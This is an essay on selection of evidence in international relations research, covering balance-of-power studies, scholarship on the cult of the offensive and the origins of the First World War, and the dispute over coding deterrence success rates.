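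Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading states. In the version published in 2005, they put the dividing line at about a third of the great powers' total military capability. A state could therefore be the strongest in Europe for decades without provoking a coalition, which helps to explain how Schroeder could find so many states doing something other than balancing. Levy and Thompson's count does not include the small states he discussed.

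Five centuries of history contain very few near-hegemons. Most lists include the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, France under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon, and Germany in the twentieth century. Dividing the struggle against Louis XIV into many shorter observations does not make it many independent tests. As with the forty books about ten events, the effective sample size is much closer to the number of episodes.

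In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) then asked whether states behave the same way towards the leading naval power. Britain had the largest navy in the nineteenth century, yet no grand coalition formed against it. Levy and Thompson examined coalitions over the same five centuries and found that balancing was much less frequent in the global maritime system than in Europe. When naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller, the reverse of what a general law of balancing would imply. States also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

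They argue that sea powers are more interested in access to markets than in taking land from other great powers. Britain's navy could blockade Prussia but could not attack Berlin. They conclude that the theory applies to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems. In their view, scholars who were puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War had applied the theory to the wrong kind of power.

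This limit narrows Waltz's theory a great deal. Levy and Thompson collected separate evidence on sea powers, as King, Keohane and Verba require when a theory is narrowed, and they gave a reason for the limit that does not depend on the results. But their European results could not show whether states balance in other continental systems, where they thought the theory might also apply.

### Systems outside modern Europe

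William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and six colleagues studied that question and reported their results in 2007 in a journal article, "Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History", and a longer book. They reason that scholars used evidence from modern Europe to develop the theory and meant it to explain modern Europe, so more European evidence cannot confirm that it holds anywhere else.

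The book has eight case studies:

- Assyria and its neighbours, 900–600 BCE
- the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BCE
- the Greek states and the rise of Rome, around 200 BCE
- ancient India, about 600–232 BCE
- ancient China up to its unification
- Rome's constitution and its expansion
- the Americas, 1400–1800
- East Asia, 1300–1900

These are not quite eight separate tests, since two chapters deal with Rome's expansion and two with the Greeks.

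The authors set out their rules before presenting the cases. States form a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. If one state dominates most of the system politically and militarily, they classify the system as mainly hierarchical, even if some independent states remain at its edges. They count a state as balancing only when it acts to check a potential hegemon of the whole system. If it allies with that potential hegemon against a local rival, it is bandwagoning.

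This last rule can reverse the coding of a famous case. During the Peloponnesian War, Sparta took Persian money to build a fleet and defeat Athens. ACOUP's *The Status Quo Coalition* (2023), a post on an ancient history blog, treats the Greek wars of 431–338 BCE as a series of balancing efforts, the first against Athens. But Persia was far larger than Athens, and if it was the potential hegemon, Sparta's alliance with it was bandwagoning under Kaufman and colleagues' rule. This rule reduces the number of balancers, whereas the Elmans' suggestion about domestic threats would increase it.

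To be fair to the theory, the authors looked at both results and behaviour. They found hegemony "over and over again" in their cases, so the theory would have failed a test of results alone. They therefore also asked whether states had tried to balance but had been too weak, too slow or too divided to succeed.

Ancient China shows how balancing could fail. In the fourth century BCE, Qin, the westernmost of seven major competing states, reformed its army and administration and grew much stronger than its neighbours. They recognised the danger and formed several alliances against it. Qin broke up the alliances by offering separate deals and bribing officials, which let it attack one state while the others waited. It conquered the remaining six between 230 and 221 BCE. A researcher who counted only anti-Qin alliances would find plenty of balancing, even though it failed to stop Qin from conquering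 every other major state.

Rome's rise was similar in this respect. ACOUP counts two or arguably three "wars of containment" in which large coalitions tried to reduce Rome's power. Rome won all of them, including the first, which was fought in Italy in the 290s BCE.

For their concluding chapter, the editors used a larger set of systems and counted how many decades each had spent with one, two or more leading powers. Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) describes this survey as covering more than forty systems and 7,500 years, which must be a total across systems, since the first states are not that old. Balanced and unbalanced arrangements were about equally common. Europe was exceptional because no single power had dominated it.

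The same essay uses China as its main evidence that domination can last, and wrongly says that the region never relapsed into a struggle between several states after 221 BCE. China was divided for most of the period from 220 to 589 CE, and again in the tenth century. Chinese unity was still remarkably durable by European standards, but a coder who accepted the essay's summary would miss several centuries of rivalry.

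The proportion of decades under one dominant power depends on both how often bids for domination succeed and how long the resulting empires last, so the figure of about half does not mean that balancing worked half the time. One conquest followed by three hundred years of stable rule adds thirty unbalanced decades to the count. If the same empire had fallen apart after thirty years, it would have added only three, though the attempt to prevent it would have failed just as completely.

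Assyria raises the further difficulty of how late a coalition can form and still count as balancing. It dominated the Middle East for much of the eighth and seventh centuries BCE, until the Babylonians and Medes combined to destroy it, taking its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BCE. A defender of Waltz could call that late balancing, and Kaufman and colleagues do examine the proposition that opposition will revive as a hegemon declines. But if a coalition that takes a century to form counts, almost any empire that eventually falls will confirm the theory.

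In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed this book with three others and thought that together they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that power naturally tends towards balance. He proposed separating balance-of-power theory from theories of why power is sometimes evenly distributed and theories of why states balance. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about the review, he wrote that the stronger versions of the theory were incompatible with the evidence. A weak version might be compatible, but only if it gave up the link between the pressures Waltz described and the results he predicted. This seems the right reading of China, where an empire formed despite obvious pressure to balance.

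### The dispute over the eight cases

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) disputed the article's verdict in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, a comment published in the same journal, the *European Journal of International Relations*. Wohlforth and his coauthors replied. One issue was whether the cases they had chosen were suitable.

The authors had a good reason for leaving Europe out, but excluding it does not determine which eight of the many remaining systems to study. The best-known international systems of the ancient world, such as those of Assyria, Rome and China, are famous because one state conquered the others. Choosing them risks selecting on the outcome, favoring cases of hegemony as the neorealists favored cases of grand coalitions. The project's case studies repeatedly ended in hegemony, while its larger survey found hegemony only about half the time. The two figures measure different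 things, so this difference does not prove that the eight cases were unrepresentative, but it is what one would expect if they were.

The surviving records make the bias worse, because large empires employ scribes, carve inscriptions and keep archives, and they sometimes destroy other people's records. According to the Chinese historian Sima Qian, the Qin government ordered the burning of the other states' chronicles in 213 BCE. A long rivalry among small states that never produced an empire may have left too few records for anyone to write a chapter about it.

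Another objection is that some of these systems may fall outside the theory's scope. In East Asia between 1300 and 1900, China was so much larger than Korea or Vietnam that they could hardly have balanced it, and Chinese rulers mostly accepted tribute and ceremony instead of trying to conquer them. A supporter of a narrower theory could exclude such a case, but Waltz cannot easily do so because he claimed that the pattern held through all the centuries. The eight cases are therefore strong evidence against his universal claim, but much weaker evidence about how often balancing fails.

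### Systems that nobody conquered

Europe's long record of balancing is subject to survivorship bias, a form of selection bias in which only the survivors of some process are available to study. This bias would remain even if scholars coded every European coalition perfectly. A system of many states produces evidence about balancing only until someone conquers it. Long-lived systems are therefore the ones in which every bid for domination failed, and a scholar who studies them will overestimate how reliably balancing works.

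An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Forty systems each face up to three bids for domination, and every bid has an even chance of success. A successful bid turns the system into an empire and ends its record. Twenty systems remain after the first round, ten after the second, and five after the third.

| Invented systems examined | Systems | Bids for domination | Bids defeated | Share defeated |
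|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those still divided at the end | 5 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Only those that became empires | 35 | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| All | 40 | 70 | 35 | 50% |

A scholar living in one of the five survivors would know of three failed attempts at domination and might well conclude that balancing reliably defeats such attempts. She would see the same record whether balancing worked 90% of the time or 10% of the time, because a system that has survived three bids has by definition defeated all three. A project that concentrated on famous empires would make the opposite error, shown in the middle row. The complete set is needed to estimate correctly how often balancing works.

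In the example all systems are equally good at resisting conquest and the survivors are just lucky, but real systems differ. If half of the forty had a 90% chance of defeating each bid and half had a 50% chance, about 15 of the first group and 2 or 3 of the second would survive all three. Europe may have been one of the favoured systems. Kaufman and colleagues report the argument that new powers on its edges, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly came in to restore the balance. Europe's record is then a reasonable guide to Europe but a poor one to places without such neighbours. The mistake also affects any forecast that treats Europe as typical, including the forecast that states will combine against whichever country leads in AI.

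Survivorship could also produce part of the pattern that Levy and Thompson found. Suppose a hundred systems each have one very strong land power, and a coalition forms against it in half of them, regardless of how dangerous it is. The coalitions always win. Where none forms, the leading power conquers the system four times out of five. Sixty systems survive, and fifty of them had a coalition, so the rate of balancing among the survivors is 83%. If the leading powers had been too weak to conquer anyone, all hundred systems would have survived and the rate would have been 50%. States would seem to balance more against strong leading powers than weak ones, even though they had reacted to both in the same way.

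The naval results partly fit this too. A leading sea power cannot conquer a continent even if nobody opposes it, so the occasions when no coalition formed remain in the record. But survivorship does not explain why stronger sea powers faced fewer coalitions than weaker ones. Levy and Thompson's account, in which other states feared navies less and often gained from working with them, explains this better. Governments were probably also more frightened of Napoleon than of some weaker French king. The example shows only that we cannot determine from the European figures alone how much of the difference came from fear and how much from survival.

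A study's end date matters for the same reason. In ACOUP's account, the Greek states balanced successfully against Athens, then Sparta, then Thebes, but failed against Macedon, which defeated them in 338 BCE. A Greek looking back in 360 BCE would have counted three successes out of three. Waltz was in much the same position when he wrote in 1979, because the modern system still exists.

Selection effects may also hide evidence that favours Waltz. When a ruler drops a plan for conquest because he expects a coalition to oppose him, balancing has worked, but a survey of bids for domination will omit the case. The European data and the eight case studies cannot show how often this happened, because both start with states that were already noticeably powerful.

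## The First World War and the theory of the cult of the offensive

Theorists of how wars start have relied much more on the First World War than theorists of balancing, who can look for evidence in many centuries. In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez describe the war as the case that attracts nearly everyone who theorises about international conflict. Historians have changed their account of its origins several times, and each change creates a problem for theories that depend on the earlier account.

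The war followed a crisis that lasted about five weeks. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. With German support, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia backed Serbia and on 30 July ordered a general mobilisation, calling up reservists and moving the army towards the frontiers. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. It invaded Belgium the next day, and Britain then joined the war against Germany.

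### How belief in attack could lead to war

In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argued that a mistaken belief had made this chain of events likely. Machine guns, barbed wire, faster-firing rifles and railways all helped defenders, yet soldiers, politicians and much of the European public thought that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that better guns favoured attack. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, but if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch overlooked that the ratio between the two sides stays the same and that the defenders can shoot from a trench.

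Van Evera took his theory mainly from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis on the security dilemma, the situation in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The dilemma gets worse when attack has the advantage, and Van Evera listed five results:

- States expand, because conquest is cheap and because they fear their neighbours will conquer them.
- Whoever mobilises or strikes first gains more.
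- Small shifts in strength matter more, so a declining state is tempted to fight while it still can. Van Evera called these opportunities "windows".
- Governments take more risks in diplomacy and try to present rivals with a fait accompli.
- They keep more secrets.

He argued that leaders who wrongly believed that attacking gave an advantage would behave in the same ways, and he found all five behaviors in 1914. Many Germans thought their country needed a larger empire to survive and could win one easily. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40%, and the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote in July that in a few years Russia would crush Germany by weight of numbers. Germany therefore encouraged Austria-Hungary to confront Serbia.

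The advantage of moving first then helped the crisis spread. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Russian leaders feared that Germany could prepare in secret and hoped to do the same. Van Evera calculated that governments detected most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so a state that prepared first gained two to four days at most. He concluded only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

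German mobilisation also led directly to an attack. Under the plan named after Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until 1906, Germany would attack France through Belgium and defeat it before Russia could bring up its larger army. German troops had to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège before Belgium could prepare its defence. The general staff kept this part of the plan from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and British leaders wrongly thought they could still negotiate after the armies had mobilised. Van Evera believed that if Europeans had understood the power of defence, the quarrel over Serbia would probably have been "a minor and soon-forgotten disturbance".

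In the companion article *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, Snyder (1984) explained why armies had adopted offensive plans when their own war games exposed the risks. Attack lets officers plan in advance, raises the army's prestige and leaves less room for politicians. Weak civilian control allowed officers to adopt the plans they preferred. In France, republican governments wanted shorter military service. Both they and the officers who wanted longer service agreed that only a professional army could attack, which gave those officers a reason to favour attack. In Russia, some generals wanted to attack Germany and others Austria-Hungary, and the army planned to do both with too few troops for either. Snyder doubted one step in Van Evera's argument. He found that no army thought a two-day lead would win the war, though Russia did worry about a sudden German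 attack on France.

### The historians in Van Evera's notes

Van Evera's notes draw on historians who disagreed with one another. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor, wrote a three-volume history that blamed German war plans most but found error and recklessness in every capital. Bernadotte Schmitt, an American, argued in a 1930 book that Germany was mainly responsible. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders had wanted the war, and Imanuel Geiss and Volker Berghahn developed similar views. Gerhard Ritter, the leading historian of the Schlieffen Plan, was one of Fischer's main opponents.

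| Step in the argument | Effect of the belief in attack | Main sources in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| German expansion | Empire seemed necessary and easy to win | Fischer, Geiss, Berghahn, wartime collections of German quotations |
| Race to mobilise | A lead of a few days seemed valuable | Albertini, Schmitt, documents edited by Geiss, memoirs |
| Preventive war | Russia's growth seemed deadly | Fischer, Geiss, Berghahn, Schmitt |
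| War plans | Germany had to attack at once, and in the west | Ritter, Albertini, Schmitt |
| Secrecy, alliances and blunders | Leaders misread one another and could not correct mistakes | Albertini, Schmitt |

About a quarter of the 183 notes in Van Evera's article cite Albertini, and about one in eight cite Fischer's *War of Illusions*. About two-thirds of the notes that cite Fischer are in the parts on expansion and preventive war, and none are in the part on the race to mobilise. Van Evera therefore relied on different historians to argue that Germany wanted war and that Europe stumbled into it.

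Some of Van Evera's sources are weak. For German ambitions he quotes *Conquest and Kultur*, which the United States government printed in 1917, the year it entered the war, and *501 Gems of German Thought*, published in London in 1916. The compilers of such books were looking for the most belligerent Germans they could find. Van Evera admits that these remarks came mostly from hawks but says they reflected common assumptions. A collection of hawkish remarks cannot establish that other Germans shared those assumptions. For fears of secret German mobilisation he relies partly on the memoirs of Joffre and of Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister. Both men had good reason after the war to present their own preparations as a response to German ones.

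The older histories also relied on flawed sources. In a survey for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, William Mulligan explains that historians between the wars worked mainly from document collections that foreign ministries had published to defend their countries. The editors of the German series left out some of the Kaiser's revealing comments and falsified other documents. Harold Temperley, one of the British editors, wrote, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth." The collections also contained little military material, so historians who used them knew much more about what ambassadors had said than about what general staffs expected.

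### The Fischer controversy

In the early 1950s most West German historians blamed the war on the international system and on modern militarism, and a commission of French and German historians recommended a similar account for school textbooks. Fischer attacked this view in books published in 1961 and 1969. He argued that German leaders had prepared for an aggressive war from December 1912. That month the Kaiser met his military chiefs, and Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, said of war "the sooner the better". In Fischer's account, German leaders hoped that expansion abroad would protect the old elites from reform at home.

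Ritter and other conservatives replied that Fischer had misread his documents and ignored the threats that Germany faced. The Kaiser's angry notes in the margins of dispatches, for example, could be evidence of a plan or of a bad temper. Both sides also cared about what the war implied for the Nazi period. Ritter wanted to keep Hitler separate from older German traditions, whereas Fischer thought those traditions had helped produce him.

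By the 1970s Fischer's view had become the orthodoxy. Mulligan attributes this partly to Fischer's evidence and clarity, but also to a younger generation of critical West German historians and to support in Britain and the United States. Fischer's two books appeared in English in 1967 and 1975. An American political scientist writing in the early 1980s would have found his work easy to obtain and widely respected, so its prominence in Van Evera's notes need not mean that Van Evera searched for a historian who suited his argument.

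Van Evera knew that historians still disagreed with Fischer, but he argued that his conclusion held either way. The cult could explain German aggression or, if Germany was more cautious, how the crisis got out of control. This keeps the theory from depending on which historians one chooses, which was Lustick's worry, but it also removes the most obvious way that historical evidence could count against it. The theory could still fail if German leaders had never believed in easy conquest, because both explanations depend on that belief.

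### Lieber's case against the theory

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argued against that belief. He mainly criticized defensive realism, the view that states mostly want security and become aggressive when conditions such as an apparent advantage for attackers make them feel unsafe. He thought the newer history better fitted offensive realism, which holds that great powers seek to dominate their region because domination is the safest position.

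Lieber argued that Germany deliberately provoked a general war to dominate Europe. This is close to Fischer's position, but Lieber thought that Fischer lacked evidence for many of his claims and that later research had supplied it.

Lieber relied especially on the German historian Stig Förster, who found that senior officers doubted they would win quickly and expected a long and bloody struggle if they did not. The elder Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870–71, thought nobody was likely to repeat his success. His nephew, the Moltke of 1914, shared many of his fears and decided not to invade the Netherlands, partly because a neutral neighbour could keep goods flowing into Germany. According to Lieber, the officers who best understood how long and bloody a war could be were among the keenest to fight one.

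Terence Zuber, a former American army officer, had argued since 1999 that the Schlieffen Plan of 1905 was never a real war plan. It used units that did not exist, and Zuber read it as an argument for a larger army. Schlieffen kept it among his private papers, and it reached the military archives only in 1931. Zuber used files from East German archives that became available after reunification. In his account, German generals invented the story of a perfect plan after the war so that they could blame their defeat on dead colleagues who had supposedly spoiled it.

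*Loss of control in July.* German leaders had assumed since 1911 or 1912 that Britain would join a continental war. They welcomed Russia's mobilisation because it let them present the war to the German public as defensive. Van Evera himself had quoted an admiral who was delighted, as the war began, that the government had made Germany look like the victim. He used the remark as evidence that the cult made aggression easy to disguise, but it fits Lieber's account at least as well.

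Some of these claims are better supported than others. On the length of the war, Förster's internal documents are better evidence than the Kaiser's promise to his troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, which Van Evera quoted from Barbara Tuchman's popular history. But Van Evera also cited the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, who reported during the crisis that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks. On Britain, Van Evera quoted Jagow declaring on 26 July that Germany was sure of English neutrality. Either Jagow did not mean it or German officials disagreed, and if they disagreed, it is misleading to say simply that "Germany" expected Britain to fight.

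Lieber's evidence also weakens the argument about preventive war less than it first appears to. Van Evera thought Russia's growth could frighten Germany only if attackers had the advantage. But the side with the larger population and economy also tends to win a long war of attrition, so a German general who expected such a war had good reason to want it before Russia grew stronger. The many German statements about fighting now rather than later are therefore still good evidence of a preventive motive, though they no longer show that a cult of the offensive produced it. Because Lieber's evidence is mostly about Germany, it does not refute what Van Evera and Snyder wrote about French and Russian plans.

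Snyder disputed Lieber's interpretation the following year, and Lieber replied, in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). Snyder's 1984 article had already described officers who knew their plans might fail but adopted them because they thought the alternatives were worse. Defensive realists could therefore accept much of Förster's evidence and still argue that offensive doctrine drove pessimistic generals. Lieber's article implies instead that men who understood the likely losses and still pressed for war must have wanted domination very badly. Both accounts predict internal doubts about the plan, so evidence of those doubts does not settle the issue.

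### Whether Lieber also chose a congenial school

Lieber had criticised theories of offensive advantage in a 2005 book, and a history in which German leaders did not overestimate the advantages of attacking supported his position. This is a reason to check how he treated the historians who disagreed, though it does not make him wrong.

Lieber's use of Zuber is the weakest part of his article. The list of Zuber's publications in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* shows a series of replies and counter-replies. Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Annika Mombauer had all published responses before Lieber's article appeared. Gerhard Gross's "There Was a Schlieffen Plan", based on new sources, came out in 2008, too late for Lieber to use. Lieber did report that critics thought Zuber had gone too far, but his abstract states without qualification that Germany did not go to war with a bold blueprint for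 quick victory. His main conclusion does not need this claim, because German leaders could have wanted to dominate Europe with or without a Schlieffen Plan.

The word "new" in Lieber's title is also selective. His account of German aims strengthened a forty-year-old view that other recent historians were moving away from. In 2007 Holger Afflerbach and David Stevenson published a volume on whether the war had been improbable. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* and Thomas Otte's *July Crisis*, both written for the centenary, are probably the fullest studies since Albertini's. Clark was harsher on France, Russia and Britain than Otte, but Mulligan reports that both rejected placing most of the blame on one country. Both also doubted that governments so divided could have had a coherent policy.

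Other historians put more of the blame on Russia. Claremont Review of Books' *Russian War Guilt* summarises Sean McMeekin's argument that Russia deliberately sought a world war. Mulligan notes that Dominic Lieven and others have heavily criticised this argument. Marc Trachtenberg takes a more moderate position. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2017), he found preventive-war thinking among Russian and French leaders as well as German ones, and faulted Fischer's account. One of Van Evera's own footnotes contains similar evidence. When someone asked the French president on 29 July whether war could still be avoided, he reportedly said that avoiding it would be a pity, because France would never find better conditions.

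Some historians still hold views closer to Fischer's. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), John Röhl argued that Germany had been ready to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia in December 1912, and that only the threat of British intervention held it back. Political scientists also still disagreed. In *Everyone's favored Year for War* (2015), Levy and Snyder debated whether all the powers had considered 1914 a good year to fight. A theorist who wants to blame Germany, blame Russia or argue that the powers stumbled into war can find a serious historian who supports that view. Lieber was right that political scientists had relied on an outdated account, but he replaced it with one side of a continuing dispute.

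### Testing a theory on the war that inspired it

The argument would have another fault even if political scientists had chosen their historians in a balanced way. Lieber points out that the main ideas of defensive realism were "largely inspired by this single historical case", and that scholars then often tested explanations built on those ideas with evidence from the same war. In a footnote, Levy and Vasquez call this a potentially serious problem.

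Near the beginning of his article, Van Evera writes that if the theory is valid, the cult of the offensive must have been a reason for the war. In the conclusion, he writes that the 1914 case "thus supports Robert Jervis". He has used the theory to identify a cause of the war, then cited that cause as evidence for the theory. He also quotes Jervis's own description of German motives in 1914 as though it were independent evidence.

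A theory built to explain a war will usually fit that war whether or not it is true. Suppose a scholar designs a theory to fit 1914 and thinks it has a 30% chance of being true. Its fit with 1914 should leave her estimate at 30%. She then tests the theory against a war she had not considered. If a true theory would fit such a war 80% of the time and a false one 40%, a match should raise her estimate to about 46%.

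Counting the case a theory came from as support for it is a different fault from relying on one school of historians. A scholar could weigh Fischer, Ritter and Albertini fairly and still count 1914 as support for a theory that came from 1914. Another could develop a theory from ancient China and then test it on 1914 using only Fischer. Reading more widely would help only the second scholar.

New evidence about the war that inspired a theory can still test that theory. Jervis and Van Evera had not seen Förster's findings or the files from East Germany, so they could not have fitted the theory to them. This evidence counted against Van Evera's view that belief in a short war was part of the cult, at least among senior German officers. Lieber's preferred theory, offensive realism, needs the same caution. Its proponents had long used imperial Germany as an example of a state seeking to dominate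 its region, so German behaviour in 1914 was hardly independent confirmation.

The First World War is especially risky for theorists because its record is so large. The historian Paul Kennedy warned that it offered enough data to suit any hypothesis a strategist wanted to advance. His article appeared in the same 1984 issue of *International Security* as Van Evera's and Snyder's.

### What remains without 1914

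The theory's logic does not depend on the case of 1914. If attack is easier than defence, states have more to fear from their neighbours and more to gain by striking first. This follows from fairly simple assumptions about governments that want to survive, and no discovery in a German archive could refute it. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often leaders believe that attack is easier, and whether that belief changes what they do.

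Levy and Vasquez argue that a good explanation of the war in 1914 should also explain why earlier crises between the same powers, in 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, did not lead to a general war. The last of these is hard for Van Evera's theory to explain, because by then Germany and France had offensive plans and Russia was adopting one. Van Evera reports that Austria-Hungary secretly mobilised troops near the Russian border in 1912 and that Russian intelligence missed it. His theory holds that this kind of head start is dangerous, yet no attack followed. The experience may have made Russia quicker to mobilise in 1914, as one observer he cites believed, but if so, the cult of the offensive led to war only in combination with a recent scare.

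The Second World War also fits the theory poorly. French generals in the 1930s trusted in fortifications and a defensive opening, which limits any claim that armies naturally prefer attack. Their belief in defence did not prevent the war, because Hitler was willing to attack anyway. One case cannot refute a theory about tendencies, but this one suggests that a state's aims may matter more than its beliefs about weapons.

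In 1998 Van Evera tried to broaden the evidence by examining Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. This was the right kind of response, although the European part again included 1914. Other theories share defensive realism's difficulty. Richard Ned Lebow's *What can International Relations Theory learn from the origins of World War I?* argues that recent historical work also raises serious problems for theories of deterrence, the balance of power and power transitions, all of which have relied on the same war as a critical case.

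## The dispute over how often deterrent threats succeed

In 1990 Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein clashed with Paul Huth and Bruce Russett over how often deterrent threats work. Deterrence means persuading another state not to do something by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. Lebow had been criticising theories of deterrence since the early 1980s, and thought recent historical work on the First World War had damaged them. The two pairs studied largely the same crises and agreed on what a success was. Huth and Russett found that threats had succeeded in 34 of 58 crises, or 59%. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of the cases they examined as real attempts at deterrence, and only two or three of those as successes.

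Both pairs used Patrick Morgan's 1977 distinction between general and immediate deterrence. General deterrence works when a hostile state sees that a challenge would be a bad idea and so never makes one. Immediate deterrence arises only after a challenge, when another state responds with its own threat. All four scholars counted cases of *extended* immediate deterrence, in which a defender threatens a challenger on behalf of a third state, the protégé. In July 1914, for example, Austria-Hungary and Germany challenged Serbia, and Russia mobilised on Serbia's behalf. Huth and Russett's data include this as a failure because the challengers attacked anyway.

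### Two rules for finding a deterrent threat

Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, began with 54 cases from 1900 to 1980, which they found in existing lists of wars and disputes, other political scientists' books and newspaper indexes. A case counted only if both sides had made an open threat. This ruled out the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950 and the Argentine invasion of the Falklands in 1982, because they judged that neither the United States nor Britain had made one beforehand. By 1988 they had revised the list to 58 cases, going back to 1885.

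Huth and Russett included a case if some of the challenger's leaders were at least considering force and this had left visible traces, such as official statements or troop movements. They deliberately did not judge how serious the challenger was. They counted deterrence as a failure if the challenger then used force on a large scale, which in the later version of their rule meant more than about 200 deaths, or if the defender made major concessions under threat. They counted every other case as a success. For example, Syria invaded Jordan in 1970 while Israel was threatening to intervene, but Huth and Russett recorded an Israeli success because the deaths fell below the threshold.

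Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, wanted evidence that the challenger really meant to attack and the defender to resist. They argued that governments move troops for many reasons, so researchers have to infer intentions from other historical evidence, especially documents. They also required the defender to have said what it would not accept, publicised its commitment, shown resolve and had the means to carry out the threat. They separated deterrence from compellence, which means making a state stop or reverse something it is already doing. They counted Jordan in 1970 as a success for compellence, because Syria had already attacked.

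Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, objected that requiring a show of resolve confuses an attempt at deterrence with something that might make it succeed. This seems right, because if weak threats don't count as threats, nobody can use the data to find out whether they fail.

Neither Huth and Russett nor Lebow and Stein included the Cuban missile crisis among their successes or failures of deterrence. Huth and Russett left it out because they were studying threats meant to deter the use of force, and Kennedy's September warning was meant to deter the deployment of missiles. Lebow and Stein pointed out that from the Soviet side the crisis was a case of extended deterrence, since one purpose of the missiles was to prevent an American invasion of Cuba.

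### Making the counts add up

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002), the best-known account of the dispute, gives several totals that look inconsistent. Most of them are consistent once the reader knows which list each refers to.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 58 | Cases in Huth and Russett's final list, 34 of them successes |
| 51 | Cases from that final list that Lebow and Stein assessed, having started from an earlier version |
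| 67 | All the cases they assessed from the 1984 and 1988 lists |
| 53 | Cases they rejected out of the 67 |
| 43 | Cases they rejected because they saw no serious intention to attack, no credible deterrent effort, or neither |
| 41 | Apparently the 51 cases minus the ten they kept |
| 10 | Cases they accepted as extended immediate deterrence |

Subtracting 53 from 67 leaves 14 cases rather than ten. According to the notes, Lebow and Stein set several more aside because there was too little evidence to code them. The gap between 43 and 53 is probably mostly compellence cases, since Lebow and Stein list eight of them.

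They first reported eight failures and three successes among the ten cases. The total was eleven because they had divided the Munich crisis of 1938 into two encounters, one a failure and the other a partial success. They later decided that Munich was a single failure, which left two successes: the United States dissuaded Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, and Egypt deterred an Israeli attack on Syria in May 1967.

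Huth and Russett rejected both cases. They said that the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid to Turkey, which was not a military threat, and that Egypt's success lasted about a week before Israel attacked in June. The two pairs of scholars therefore did not agree on any successful threat.

### Turkey in 1946

In 1946 the Soviet Union pressed Turkey for a share in the defence of the Turkish Straits, the passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The United States backed Turkey and sent warships. Turkey held out, and the Soviets did not attack.

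Huth and Russett used several secondary sources but relied most on British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements in March, held in the Foreign Office archives. They considered the movements and the Soviet statements "consistent with a possible intention to use force", which was enough to count as a challenge. They thought it irrelevant whether Turkish or American officials had expected an attack, because they were coding what the Soviets did. There was no attack and no major concession, so the American effort counts as a success under their rule.

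Lebow and Stein read different historians, Harry Howard and Anthony De Luca, who described the Soviet pressure as purely diplomatic and did not mention an impending attack. Lebow and Stein also cited Bruce Kuniholm's history of the early Cold War in the region, but alongside a review of it by the historian Melvyn Leffler that they called "devastating". They concluded that the Soviets had not been planning to attack, so there was nothing to deter and the case should be dropped.

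The Soviet archives were closed, so neither pair could check what Stalin intended. Huth and Russett's evidence is closer to the events, but troop movements that fit a possible attack also fit a bluff. Lebow and Stein gave a reason for preferring one school of historians, but their conclusion still depends on whether Leffler was right about Kuniholm. Lustick described this problem of source selection six years later.

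Lebow and Stein drop Turkey from the table rather than moving it from success to failure. They do the same with most of the cases they dispute, so the gap between the 59% and 20% success rates came mainly from disagreement about which episodes to count.

### Huth and Russett's reply

Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein that intentions matter. But they argued that a researcher who judges intentions needs written rules that do not depend on knowing how the crisis ended, and Lebow and Stein had not supplied any. They quoted an earlier book in which Lebow advised a researcher faced with opposite interpretations to "adopt what appears to him the most convincing". They pointed out that many governments had not released the documents Lebow and Stein's method required. Yet Lebow and Stein had judged the challenger's intentions uncertain in only one case, Indonesia's threat to seize West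 Irian from the Dutch in the early 1960s.

The reply also argued that requiring serious intent biases the sample. Lebow and Stein wanted to know whether leaders who badly want something misjudge the risks. Studying determined challengers makes sense for that question but much less for estimating how often threats work, because these challengers are the hardest to stop.

Requiring documents as proof of intent could make this worse. Suppose sixty challengers fully intend to attack, and threats stop thirty of them while the other thirty attack. An attack is good proof of intent, but the archives prove it for only five of the thirty who stopped. A careful coder would find thirty failures and five successes, a success rate of 14% when the true rate was 50%.

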